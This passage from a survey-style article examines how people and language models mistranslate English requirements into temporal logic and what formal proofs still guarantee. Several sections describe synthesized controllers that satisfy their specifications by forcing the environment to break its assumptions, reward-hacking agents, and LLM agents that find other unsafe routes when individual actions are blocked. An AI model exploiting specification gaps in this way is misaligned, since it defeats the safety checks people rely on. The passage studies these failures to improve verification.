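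Bayat and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how five measures of complexity affect the chance of a correct translation. The strongest predictor was the size (states plus transitions) of the formula's Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The table gives the combined results for five models. Each coefficient is for a one-standard-deviation increase in one measure with the others held fixed, and the last column converts it into a change in the odds of success.

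| Measure | Coefficient | Significant in | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton size | −0.815 | 4 of 5 models | 0.44 |
| Size of the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark | −0.438 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 |
| Depth of nested temporal operators | −0.257 | 5 of 5 | 0.77 |
| Length of the English text | −0.090 | 1 of 5 | 0.91 |
| Size of the formula as written | −0.088 | 0 of 5 | 0.92 |

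For instance, a sentence with a 68% chance of success would have about a 48% chance if its automaton were one standard deviation larger. The length of the text and of the original formula mattered much less, so the difficulty comes mostly from the complexity of the behaviour described. However, the measures overlap, so exactly how much each contributes is uncertain.

The August 2026 study found a kind of difficulty that these measures would miss. It rated the override requirement "medium", but only 5 of 30 attempts succeeded, while all 30 succeeded for a requirement it rated "hard". The hard requirement describes a failed connection that the system retries until one of several stopping conditions occurs, so its phrases correspond neatly to "if" and "until". The override requirement has a short formula, but the word "except" does not show which way the implication should run.

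Bayat and colleagues could hardly have detected this effect, because they generated their English sentences from formulas. Even after paraphrasing, such sentences are probably closer to the logic than sentences written by engineers.

Real legal text is harder still to translate. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model translators formalize short robot instructions and sections of Virginia's driving law in finite-trace LTL (LTLf). All four gave equivalent formulas for 87% of the instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. The legal sections were much longer, averaging 273 words to the instructions' 9, but they also contain exceptions and cross-references, so length alone may not explain the difference. Equivalent formulas can all be wrong, but when formulas differ in meaning, at most one of those meanings can match a single intent.

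Some apparent errors come from the tests themselves. Saha and colleagues cite the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." Its reference formula allows the robot to visit AP2 before AP1, although "first" suggests otherwise. They removed 60 instruction-formula pairs, about 31%, from two datasets because of this kind of ambiguity.

### Too weak or too strong?

Danso and colleagues checked whether the correct formula entailed the model's formula, meaning that the model's formula accepts every trace the correct one accepts, and whether the reverse held. On average, the correct formula entailed the model's in 34.45% of cases, the model's entailed the correct one in 31.51%, and the two were equivalent in 24.37%. Subtracting the equivalent formulas, which entail each other, leaves about 10% that were strictly too weak and 7% that were strictly too strong. In the remaining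 cases, neither formula entailed the other or the software could not compare them.

The paper interprets the same numbers as a tendency towards over-specification, or formulas that are too strong, but its own definitions support the opposite reading. It calls the 34.45% figure "soundness", which two captions define as the correct formula entailing the model's formula. A model's formula that passes this test but is not equivalent to the correct one is too weak. The results may be mislabelled, since a note to another table swaps the labels, but the definitions beside the figures agree with each other.

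The same subtraction gives the following results elsewhere in the paper:

| Results | Equivalent | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompts | 32% | 16% | 14% |
| Detailed prompts | 32% | 16% | 12% |
| Python prompts | 46% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 on 56 sentences from the 2022 study | 46–54% | 17–26% | 7–13% |

Too-weak formulas are the most common error in every row and in all six settings behind the Claude 4.5 figures. However, these results use the same labels as the main results, so they can't rule out a labelling mistake.

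The subtraction is also approximate. For one set of security requirements, it gives a negative share of too-strong formulas, which is impossible if all the rates cover the same answers. The security results show no consistent tendency towards formulas that are too weak or too strong, and the paper found no systematic bias in formulas with past-time operators. The evidence therefore supports a modest tendency towards formulas that are too weak, mostly in older models.

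### Do models make human mistakes?

People and automated translators both leave out temporal operators, apply conditions at the wrong time, and confuse "until" with "weak until". Quansah and Bonnah often found the "until" error in written formulas, whereas *Little Tricky Logic* found it mainly when people read formulas. But the questions that asked people to write formulas gave them few chances to make that mistake, so the difference may come from the tests.

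Automated translators may leave out G, the most common human mistake, more often than the counts suggest. The August 2026 study gives (f ∨ ¬a) ⇒ X e as an example of a GPT 5.2 answer. This formula constrains only the first two states, but the researchers counted every answer to that requirement as correct. If the requirement was meant to hold at all times, as most are, then the model left out a G and the reviewers accepted the error.

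Inventing propositions seems to be a mistake only machines make, perhaps because people in the light-panel studies had only three lights to write about. An engineer choosing among hundreds of variables might also pick one that doesn't exist or means something else.

If models and people make similar errors, that doesn't prove the models learned human misconceptions. Danso and colleagues used sentences from *Little Tricky Logic*, but did not sort the models' errors by that paper's categories. Models might have learned mistakes from formulas that people wrote, and Andresel and colleagues showed that changing an example in a prompt can change a translator's answer. But people and models may also misread English independently, since writers often leave "always" unsaid.

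Some machine errors are persistent, as errors caused by a misconception would be. In the August 2026 study, four of the six models got the override requirement wrong in all five attempts. On three other requirements, only about two thirds of attempts succeeded, but every model succeeded at least once, so those failures look more like slips.

A model can know what the operators mean and still make translation errors. When Danso and colleagues presented LTL as Python code, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 98% to 100% of traces correctly but translated only 61% to 64% of sentences correctly, even though the translation prompt included code that defined every operator. A direct test for misconceptions would have a model read an operator, write it and check it against traces, to see whether the same wrong meaning appears in all three tasks.

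## What does a proof still guarantee when the specification is wrong?

A proof that a system meets a formula stays valid when the formula is wrong, but it may not show that the system does what the formula's author intended. If the formula is too strong, the system still behaves acceptably, but if it is too weak, the system may misbehave in any way the formula doesn't forbid. The danger is greatest when software builds the system from the formula, because the formula is its only information about the intent.

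### Which errors undermine a proof?

Let I be the set of traces the author would accept, L(φ) the set that the formula φ accepts, and S the set that the system can produce. A proof establishes that

S ⊆ L(φ)

which means that every trace in S is also in L(φ). The author wants to know whether S ⊆ I, and that depends on how L(φ) relates to I.

One of the earlier formulas for "red is on exactly once", r ∧ X G ¬r, is too strong, so L(φ) ⊆ I. If a panel passes the check, then S ⊆ L(φ) ⊆ I, and the panel is good. However, some good panels fail the check. In synthesis, a formula that is too strong may rule out every possible system.

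The popular answer F(r ∧ X G ¬r) is too weak. A proof of it still rules out a light that flashes forever, but not the traces in L(φ) that lie outside I, such as two flashes followed by darkness. With r ∧ X ¬r, neither L(φ) nor I contains the other, so a panel that violates the intent can pass and one that meets it can fail.

When a check fails, the counterexample is a trace in S but not in L(φ). If the formula is too weak, the trace is also outside I, so the fault is real. If the formula is too strong, the trace may be in I, so the fault may not be real.

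| Formula | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every trace is acceptable | The counterexample is a real fault |
| Too strong | Every trace is acceptable | The counterexample may be acceptable |
| Too weak | Some traces may be unacceptable | The counterexample is a real fault |
| Neither contains the other | Some traces may be unacceptable | The counterexample may be acceptable |

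A formula weaker than the intended requirement is still useful for finding faults, and a stronger one is still useful for ruling them out. However, a false alarm from a formula that is too strong comes with a trace that may show the author the formula is wrong, while a false approval from one that is too weak comes with no trace.

Most systems have to meet several formulas at once, so the specification accepts only the traces that all of them accept. One formula can therefore reject traces that another wrongly accepts. For example, F(r ∧ X G ¬r) and G(r ⇒ X G ¬r) together mean that red is on exactly once, although neither does alone. Adding formulas cannot fix one that is too strong, because each addition can only remove traces.

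### Errors in assumptions work the other way round

Few systems can do their job in every environment, so engineers often write specifications of the form A ⇒ B, meaning that if the environment does A, the system does B. Every trace on which A is false satisfies this formula. If A is too strong, it is false on more traces than it should be, which makes the specification as a whole too weak. An A that is too weak makes the specification too strong. A proof is still sound in that case, but it may be impossible for any system to meet the specification.

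Both errors occurred when Maoz and Ringert used software to generate the controller for a small robot that carries cargo between stations (*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, 2016). GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for specifications that consist of assumptions and guarantees. Engineers like it because synthesis is far faster than for general LTL.

One early assumption, G(turning ⇒ X clear), was that whenever the forklift turned, its path would be clear in the next state. The researchers inspected the resulting controller and saw nothing wrong. In the real room, the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. The weaker assumption G(turning ⇒ F clear), that the path would eventually clear, would have solved that problem. But it was still too strong, and the researchers saw the forklift turn once and then wait for the obstacle to disappear. Their final assumption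 was that the path will clear unless the forklift stops or drives forward.

The researchers also tried to require that the forklift leave a station only after picking up cargo. No controller could guarantee this, because the assumptions did not ensure that a station would have any cargo. The missing assumption was too complicated to express in GR(1), so they weakened the guarantee to let the forklift leave empty. An assumption that is too weak doesn't directly endanger a proof, but it can lead engineers to prove a weaker guarantee.

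A reasonable assumption can also turn out false during operation. The specification assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still. On one occasion, the sensor wrongly detected a station, the forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading showed no station. From then on, the forklift stopped repeatedly. On another occasion, flickering distance readings broke the assumption that there are at most two low obstacles between stations, and the forklift drove on without stopping for obstacles. In both cases, the controller still satisfied the specification. An assumption of the form "always p" stays false once p has failed, so nothing the forklift did afterwards could make the implication from assumptions to guarantees false.

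### Systems that software builds from the formula

Suppose two teams use F(r ∧ X G ¬r). The first team programs the panel from the English requirement and uses the formula only to check the result. Its panel may well flash exactly once, because the programmers intended that. The second team gives the formula to a synthesis program. Two flashes satisfy the formula as well as one does, so the number of flashes depends on details of the synthesis algorithm.

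Reinforcement learning carries the same risk if an agent's reward depends only on whether the formula is true. Intended and unintended traces that satisfy the formula then earn the same reward, and the agent may learn to produce whichever kind it finds more easily.

With assumptions, a synthesized system has an additional way to satisfy its specification, which is to make the environment break them. An early version of the forklift did this. Its specification contained two assumptions, roughly:

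- G(stopped ⇒ (station ⇔ X station)): while the forklift stands still, the station sensor's reading does not change.
- G(forward ⇒ F ¬station): if the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

Each assumption is plausible on its own, but the controller made them conflict. It drove the forklift forward at a station and, if the forklift was still there in the next state, stopped it forever. The first assumption then requires the sensor to keep reporting a station, while the second requires it to eventually stop reporting one because the forklift has driven forward. No environment can satisfy both, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true even if the forklift never delivers anything.

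Maoz and Ringert found the cause only because they had extended their tool to record why the controller makes each move, and one possible reason was "preventing" an assumption from holding. This controller had 80 states, few enough to examine by hand, but the final ones had about 3,000. One way to repair the assumption is to write it as G(forward ⇒ F(¬station ∨ ¬forward)). Stopping then satisfies the assumption, so the forklift can no longer avoid meeting its guarantees by stopping.

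Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that can drive into one of the other robot's corners and stay there forever. This makes the assumption false, so the controlled robot no longer has to visit its own corners. The researchers write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

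A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force its environment to break the assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and concluded that they often lack this property. Their tool also finds a smallest set of assumptions that causes the problem.

Engineers can also change the synthesis algorithm instead of repairing the specification. Majumdar and colleagues require that at every point the environment can still meet its recurring assumptions, such as visiting a corner again and again. In the maze, their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the other to pass. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise synthesize controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even where the specification would allow it.

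No LTL formula can express the requirement in the maze example. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, but whether "the other robot can still reach its corner" depends on what else could have happened. Even a carefully written formula may therefore miss part of the author's intent, because no set of traces can capture that part.

### Twenty requirements

Real specifications often contain dozens of formulas. If there are 20, each is correct with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, then the probability that all are correct is

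0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the author would need about 99.5% accuracy on each.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. People hold stable misconceptions, language models repeat the same mistakes, and some requirements are much harder than others. The average accuracy alone barely narrows down the answer, as these examples show. In each, the average accuracy is 95% and the expected number of wrong formulas is one.

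| How the errors arise | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same probability for every formula | 36% |
| Independently, but 18 formulas are certain to be right and two are coin tosses | 25% |
| Nine authors in ten make no errors, and the tenth has a misconception that spoils half of all formulas | About 90% |
| Exactly one formula is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one | 0% |

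A specification is more likely to be entirely correct when errors come from shared misconceptions than when they are independent, but a specification with one error is also more likely to have many. In the third example, an author who makes any error gets about ten formulas wrong. Finding one error is therefore a strong reason to distrust the other formulas.

A proof still rules out bad behavior when a formula's only error is being too strong. If 5% of formulas are wrong and half of the errors are of this kind, each formula has a 97.5% chance of letting nothing bad through. With independent errors, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. The chance that the specification as a whole lets nothing bad through could be higher, because other formulas may exclude what a weak one allows.

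### Putting a number on the translation

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to limit the chance that an automated translator produces the wrong formula. The user chooses a success rate, such as 95%, and the method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a confidence threshold from a sample of cases with known answers.

The method builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it asks a language model ten times for the next operator or proposition and counts how often each answer comes up. The researchers first run this procedure with two language models on 200 instructions whose correct formulas they know. For each instruction, they record the lowest share of the ten answers that was correct at any step with either model. For a 95% target, they set a threshold that this lowest share meets or exceeds in at least 191 of the 200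 instructions.

For each new instruction, the method keeps every answer that reaches the threshold. If only one does, it goes into the formula. If several do, the method repeats the vote with a second model and keeps only the answers supported in both votes. If several still remain, the user chooses.

With these rules, the method produces a correct formula with at least the chosen probability if new instructions come from the same distribution as the 200 and the user always chooses the right answer when it is among the options. This probability is an average over instructions, so a translator could meet a 95% target and still fail every time on a rare type of sentence.

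In tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99% gave actual rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, users had to help with only 4% of the formulas. A version that always took GPT-4o's most frequent answer succeeded 87.4% of the time. If someone translates 20 requirements, each with a true success rate of 99%, the chance of at least one error is at most 20 times 1%, or 20%, even if the errors are related. The chance that all 20 are correct is therefore at least 80%.

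The guarantee failed when the type of task changed. Sundarsingh and colleagues set the threshold using delivery tasks, then tested the method on instructions about communication, exploration and talking to people. It succeeded 84.5% of the time, against a target of 99%. Engineers often want a translator for a new system, so the guarantee may not hold when they most need it.

Whether a specification is correct also depends on whose reading of the instruction counts. One instruction tells a robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" something from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot has reached street 4. The researchers chose the first reading for their data and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently could get worse results. The condition about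 the user is also hard to meet, since people often approved wrong specifications in the experiments on reading them.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to accept a translator's formula, without changing the translator. It combines two signs that the formula may be wrong: a back-translation into English that does not match the original instruction, and disagreement among five repeated translations. It then uses conformal methods to set a cut-off that keeps the probability of accepting a wrong formula within a chosen limit, such as 10%.

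That probability covers all instructions, including those whose formulas the method rejects. On a collection of STL requirements, GPT-5.2 got between 42% and 55% of the formulas wrong, depending on difficulty. With a budget of 10%, the method accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If it used the whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong (0.10 / 0.347). That is lower than GPT-5.2's original error rate, but "10% risk" does not mean that nine in ten accepted formulas are correct.

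For LTL, where the translator got 50% to 65% of the formulas wrong, the method could not certify a 10% budget and rejected everything. Repeating the translation is an imperfect way to detect errors, because 37.5% of the STL formulas on which the repeated translations agreed were still wrong. The collection also contained 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and no method that considers only the sentence and its translation can resolve those conflicts.

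### Limiting the damage from a broken assumption

Other researchers accept that assumptions will sometimes fail and try to stop one failure from cancelling every guarantee. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, do this by replacing true and false with five truth values. For the formula G p, these record how badly p falls short of "always":

| How often p holds | G p | F G p | G F p | F p | Value |
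|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| In all but finitely many states | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0111 |
| Infinitely often, and also fails infinitely often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| In only finitely many states, but at least one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |

In robust LTL, an implication gets the full value 1111 if the value of its right side is at least as high as that of its left side. Otherwise it gets the value of its right side. Suppose p means that the forklift's sensors agree with reality and q means that the forklift stops for obstacles. In ordinary LTL, a single wrong reading makes G p ⇒ G q true whatever the forklift does. In robust LTL, if the sensors are wrong only finitely many times, the implication gets 1111 only if the forklift also violates q only finitely many times.

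*Being correct is not enough* (2021) describes a case study in which a system's assumption failed only finitely often, but its guarantee failed infinitely often. The specification was still satisfied under ordinary LTL. Under robust LTL, its value was 0011, which reveals the problem.

"Finitely often" can still mean many times, and even one collision is too many for a forklift working among people. Robust LTL also doesn't distinguish between one broken assumption and several. For GR(1) formulas, it guarantees little once an assumption fails. It then requires only that, if each assumed event happens at least once, each guaranteed event does too. A forklift that delivers one load and then parks permanently could meet that requirement.

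Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, aim to keep as many guarantees as possible when an assumption fails. In their example, a vacuum robot must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the GR(1) formula no longer requires the robot to visit any room. The researchers instead compute a strategy for each possible set of working doors. The robot watches which doors open and gradually shifts to the strategy for those doors.

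This approach provably settles, eventually, on a strategy that meets as many guarantees as possible, as long as the doors do not react to the robot and never stay shut for longer than some fixed time. In tests, this took a few hundred steps. The number of strategies doubles with every added assumption, so the method suits specifications with few assumptions.

All these methods take the formula as given. If an author leaves out G and writes r ⇒ F b, the robust version also checks for red only in the initial state. The methods help when a correctly stated assumption fails in practice, but they can't recover a requirement the author never wrote down.

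### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three research systems whose developers had proved them correct, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

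Most of these bugs came from overly strong assumptions, because the proofs relied on surrounding software that did not behave as expected. For example, a proof that assumes each message arrives at most once guarantees nothing on a network that sometimes delivers duplicates. Three systems are too few to estimate how common each type of bug is, and none had specifications written as LTL formulas like the ones above. Still, the study suggests that wrong specifications caused a minority of the failures.

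In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, on millions of random programs. They found optimization errors in every compiler they tested except CompCert, which has a proof that compiling preserves a program's meaning. But one version of CompCert could generate instructions containing numbers too large for the processor's format. The proof did not rule this out because the formal description of the processor had left out the size limit.

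In both studies, the verified parts were unusually reliable. Most of the remaining bugs were at the boundary between the formal description and something unverified.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

The same questions are central to a dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing is not enough for AI systems that could do great harm. It proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, which others can audit.

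Such a proof shows that if the world behaves as the model allows, the AI's effects stay within the specification. For the AI to be safe in reality, the model has to allow everything that can happen, and the specification has to allow only acceptable outcomes. Neither has to be exact. A specification could forbid far more than necessary and the safety guarantee would still hold, which answers one common objection, that nobody can write down everything people value.

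A cautious specification can make a system less useful. A controller for a chemical plant can keep well within safe temperatures and pressures and still do its job. It is much less clear what a cautious specification would look like for an assistant that writes software, negotiates and sends emails. Forbidding every action that might harm someone would forbid almost everything, while forbidding only known harms would still allow unforeseen ones.

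Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantee applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a trustworthy model of what it does in the body, and no such model exists. A specification that allowed only sequences already known to be harmless would be safe, but it would also exclude most of the new medicines that make the proposed AI attractive.

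Supporters can also point out that a model can represent uncertainty by allowing many possible outcomes, so it need not predict everything. But the more outcomes it allows, the harder it is to prove that any useful action is safe. Maoz and Ringert had the same problem with the forklift when their assumptions were too weak for any controller to meet the guarantee.

A capable AI that searches for plans that pass the verifier may, like a synthesis program, find plans that satisfy the formula but are unacceptable to people. The forklift's controller did this without being intelligent. A gap in the specification that a human engineer would never happen to exploit could therefore matter a great deal.

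In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an AI agent's whole task. They identify specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, though newer models may do much better.

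The review also describes an experiment in which software blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this and most of their other main findings as low or very low, since each rests on one or two studies. But the result is expected from the analysis of weak formulas, because blocking individual actions still allows any harmful sequence of actions that the rules don't cover.

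The proposal is most convincing for systems with a narrow task, a well-understood environment and harms that engineers can define in advance. For general-purpose agents, its supporters still have to show that a specification can exclude serious harm and still leave the agent useful.

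## Do patterns, structured English and teaching prevent the mistakes?

Ready-made patterns prevent some mistakes. In an experiment at the University of Vienna, students who wrote business rules with patterns scored 47% to 50% for getting the meaning right, while those who used LTL scored 28% to 31%. A pattern saves the author from building a formula, but the author can still choose the wrong pattern. Structured English and teaching tools based on known misconceptions may help too, but there is much less evidence that they do.

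### A pattern and a scope

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) suspected that most requirements belong to a few types, and in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* they wrote reusable formulas for each type. Someone writing a specification chooses a pattern, which describes what has to happen, and a scope, which describes the part of the trace where the pattern applies.

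| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens |
| Universality | p holds all the time |
| Existence | p happens at least once |
| Bounded existence | p happens a given number of times |
| Response | s follows every p |
| Precedence | p happens only after s has happened |

Two other patterns extend response and precedence to sequences of events. A pattern's scope can be the whole trace, the part before r, the part after q, every stretch between q and r, or every stretch after q until r.

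For example, suppose that a lift's door must not open between departure and arrival. This is absence of "open" between "depart" and "arrive", and the formula is

G((depart ∧ F arrive) ⇒ ((¬open) U arrive))

G applies the rule to every departure, F arrive restricts it to departures followed by an arrival, and U requires the door to stay closed from the departure state up to, but not including, the arrival state. Forgetting the G is the most common mistake in handwritten LTL, and an author who uses the pattern can't make it.

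But the author can still choose the wrong scope. Suppose the lift leaves, gets stuck between floors for ever and opens its door. Because it never arrives, F arrive is false and the formula accepts the trace. To keep the door closed in this case too, the author needs the scope "after depart until arrive":

G(depart ⇒ ((G ¬open) ∨ ((¬open) U arrive)))

The two scopes sound almost the same in English, and they differ only when the lift fails to arrive.

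The bounded existence pattern can cause a similar mistake. Dwyer and colleagues' example is a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice before it opens its doors there. Their formula, with five nested untils, counts an uninterrupted stay at the floor as one arrival, however many states it lasts. That makes sense for a lift, but the same method applied to "red is on exactly once" would give a formula that accepts red being on for two states in a row and then off for ever, as the popular wrong answer does. A later paper, *Events in Property Patterns*, extends the patterns to changes of value, so that authors can distinguish a light turning on from a light being on.

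The ready-made formulas can also be wrong. Take the rule that after someone arms an alarm, nobody opens the door without first entering a code. This is precedence with the scope "after armed", for which the 1999 paper gives

(G ¬armed) ∨ F(armed ∧ ((¬open) U (code ∨ G ¬open)))

In the trace armed, open, armed, then nothing for ever, someone opens the door without a code. The formula still accepts the trace, because F can be satisfied at the second "armed" state, after which the door stays closed. Czepa and colleagues describe this scope as starting at the first occurrence, and on that reading the formula is too weak. The error is the same as in F(r ∧ X G ¬r), and replacing F(…) with (¬armed) U (…) corrects it. An error in a template affects everyone who uses it, but correcting the template once fixes the error for all of them.

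### How many requirements fit a pattern?

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They matched 511 (92%) to a pattern. The response pattern accounted for 245, and the response, universality and absence patterns together accounted for about 80%. Most specifications applied to the whole trace.

The team and its students wrote 139 of the specifications after developing the patterns, and all 139 matched a pattern. Without those, the match rate is still 89% (372 of 416).

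This shows that a suitable pattern usually exists, but not that authors will choose it. About ten of the collected specifications, or 2%, were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its English description or made no sense. That is far below the error rates in the user studies, but many of the specifications were finished versions from published work, and some had no English description to compare them with. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications more accurate, but noted that only experiments with people could settle the question.

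### An experiment with 215 students

In one such experiment, Czepa and colleagues randomly assigned students to write rules in LTL, with patterns, or in Event Processing Language (EPL), a language for searching streams of events. An EPL specification starts as satisfied or violated, and each query in it changes that verdict when it finds a match.

Students had a week to study a short introduction to their notation, then 90 minutes to formalize rules for five tasks on paper, with the relevant activities and events supplied. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during all cleaning once someone has found lead contamination in a building, until the renovation ends. Three experts graded each answer separately for syntax and meaning, and discussed any large differences. The table shows the average marks for meaning, with the average time in brackets.

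| Group | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% (43 min) | 50% (49 min) | 38% (45 min) |
| Master's students | 31% (52 min) | 47% (56 min) | 50% (59 min) |
| Students with at least a year's industry experience | 31% (49 min) | 49% (49 min) | 44% (49 min) |

The last row overlaps with the other two. In every row, patterns had a statistically significant advantage over LTL in meaning. Their advantage over EPL was significant only among the bachelor's students. None of the differences in time was significant.

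The researchers excluded eight people, five of them from the pattern group. Some of those five had drawn diagrams or used another notation instead, possibly because they found patterns difficult. But the exclusions can't explain the pattern group's whole advantage. Even if every excluded master's student had scored zero, the averages would have been about 40% for patterns and 29% for LTL.

Patterns handle some details that people get wrong when writing LTL. For example, the precedence pattern accepts traces in which neither event happens, whereas the LTL formula that Czepa and colleagues gave for their rule about activities 1 and 2 rejects them.

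The pattern users still lost about half the marks for meaning. The results may also be too favourable to patterns, since every task could be solved with them. The results don't show how people cope with a requirement that fits no pattern.

Patterns also seem to make specifications easier to read. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments with 216 participants in total. Each participant saw a specification, a trace and a truth value, and judged whether the truth value was correct. Participants understood patterns best, then EPL, then LTL. Unlike in the writing experiment, the groups usually also differed significantly in speed.

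### Requirements with fixed fields

Structured English is meant to let engineers write something close to an ordinary requirement while software produces the formula. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a prominent example. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists its uses in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. A requirement in FRET's language, FRETISH, has up to six main fields. The example below is a requirement for a lung ventilator, taken from *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025).

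| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in StartUpMode mode | Limits the requirement to part of the trace |
| Condition | when initDone | Triggers the response |
| Component | Controller | Names the responsible part of the system |
| Shall | shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement |
| Timing | at the next timepoint | Says when the response has to hold |
| Response | satisfy SelfTestMode | Says what has to be true |

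Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. The options for scope, condition and timing select a template, and FRET fills in the propositions. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that FRET originally had 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates. A new type of condition and an optional field for probabilities have since increased the number to 560.

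The new type of condition uses the word "whenever", while the older type uses "upon". Compare two requirements for a warning lamp:

- Upon limit the lamp shall immediately satisfy warning.
- Whenever limit the lamp shall immediately satisfy warning.

"Upon" triggers the response when the condition changes from false to true, or if it is already true at the start of the scope. "Whenever" triggers the response in every state where the condition is true. In LTL, the requirements amount to

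(limit ⇒ warning) ∧ G((¬limit ∧ X limit) ⇒ X warning)

G(limit ⇒ warning)

If a sensor is over its limit from the start and stays there, a lamp that lights only in the first state satisfies the "upon" version but not the "whenever" version.

#### What the fields prevent

Someone writing in FRETISH doesn't have to nest temporal operators or remember to put G around a rule. The order of the fields also determines how the parts of the sentence group together.

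FRET's developers have also tested the translation of templates into formulas. For the probabilistic templates, their software generates random models and uses each template's intended meaning to work out whether a model should satisfy it. It then compares that answer with a model checker's result for the formula. A similar test could catch errors like the one in the alarm formula.

The position of a field can also prevent errors. Suppose a fire breaks out in 1% of runs and the sprinklers never work. The statement "if there is a fire, the sprinklers start" is still true in 99% of runs, so the system would satisfy a requirement that it hold with probability at least 0.95. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the probability field after the condition, so the probability applies to what happens once there is a fire.

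#### What the fields leave to the author

FRETISH gives each sentence a fixed meaning, but the writer may intend a different one. It treats "when", "where" and "if" as synonyms for "upon", although in ordinary English "when the limit is exceeded" can easily mean "for as long as the limit is exceeded". *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to write the structured English, reports this ambiguity in a real aircraft requirement. The phrase "Exceeding sensor limits" could mean either "upon limit" or "whenever limit".

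Timing words can mislead as well. Suppose an autopilot should maintain altitude while the pilot has selected altitude hold, and an engineer writes:

If altitude_hold the autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude.

"Always" here means from the trigger onwards, so the formula is G(altitude_hold ⇒ G maintain_altitude). Once the pilot has selected altitude hold, the aircraft must never change altitude again, even after the pilot switches altitude hold off. Replacing "if" with "whenever" and "always" with "immediately" gives the intended requirement.

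A missing timing field means "eventually", which is easy to overlook. Farrell and colleagues worked on an engine controller that had to keep quantities such as overshoot within acceptable limits despite sensor faults. One of their requirements was:

if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

The requirement has no timing field, so a controller could miss its objectives for an hour after a fault and still satisfy the formula. If the engineers wanted the objectives to hold throughout the fault, the requirement is too weak.

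FRET explains each requirement in words and diagrams, and can simulate it, to help authors notice such problems. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes these features as a response to the subtleties of temporal requirements. These features help only if the author carefully compares the explanation with what they intended.

#### Evidence from case studies

The evidence for FRET's benefits is mainly engineers' experience. In the engine project, 14 English requirements grew to 42 in FRET as the team talked to domain experts and examined test cases. This suggests that formalizing requirements can uncover missing details, but the same discussions might have uncovered them without FRET. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that neither the formal methods specialists nor the requirements engineers faced a steep learning curve,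 but this was the team's impression rather than a measured result.

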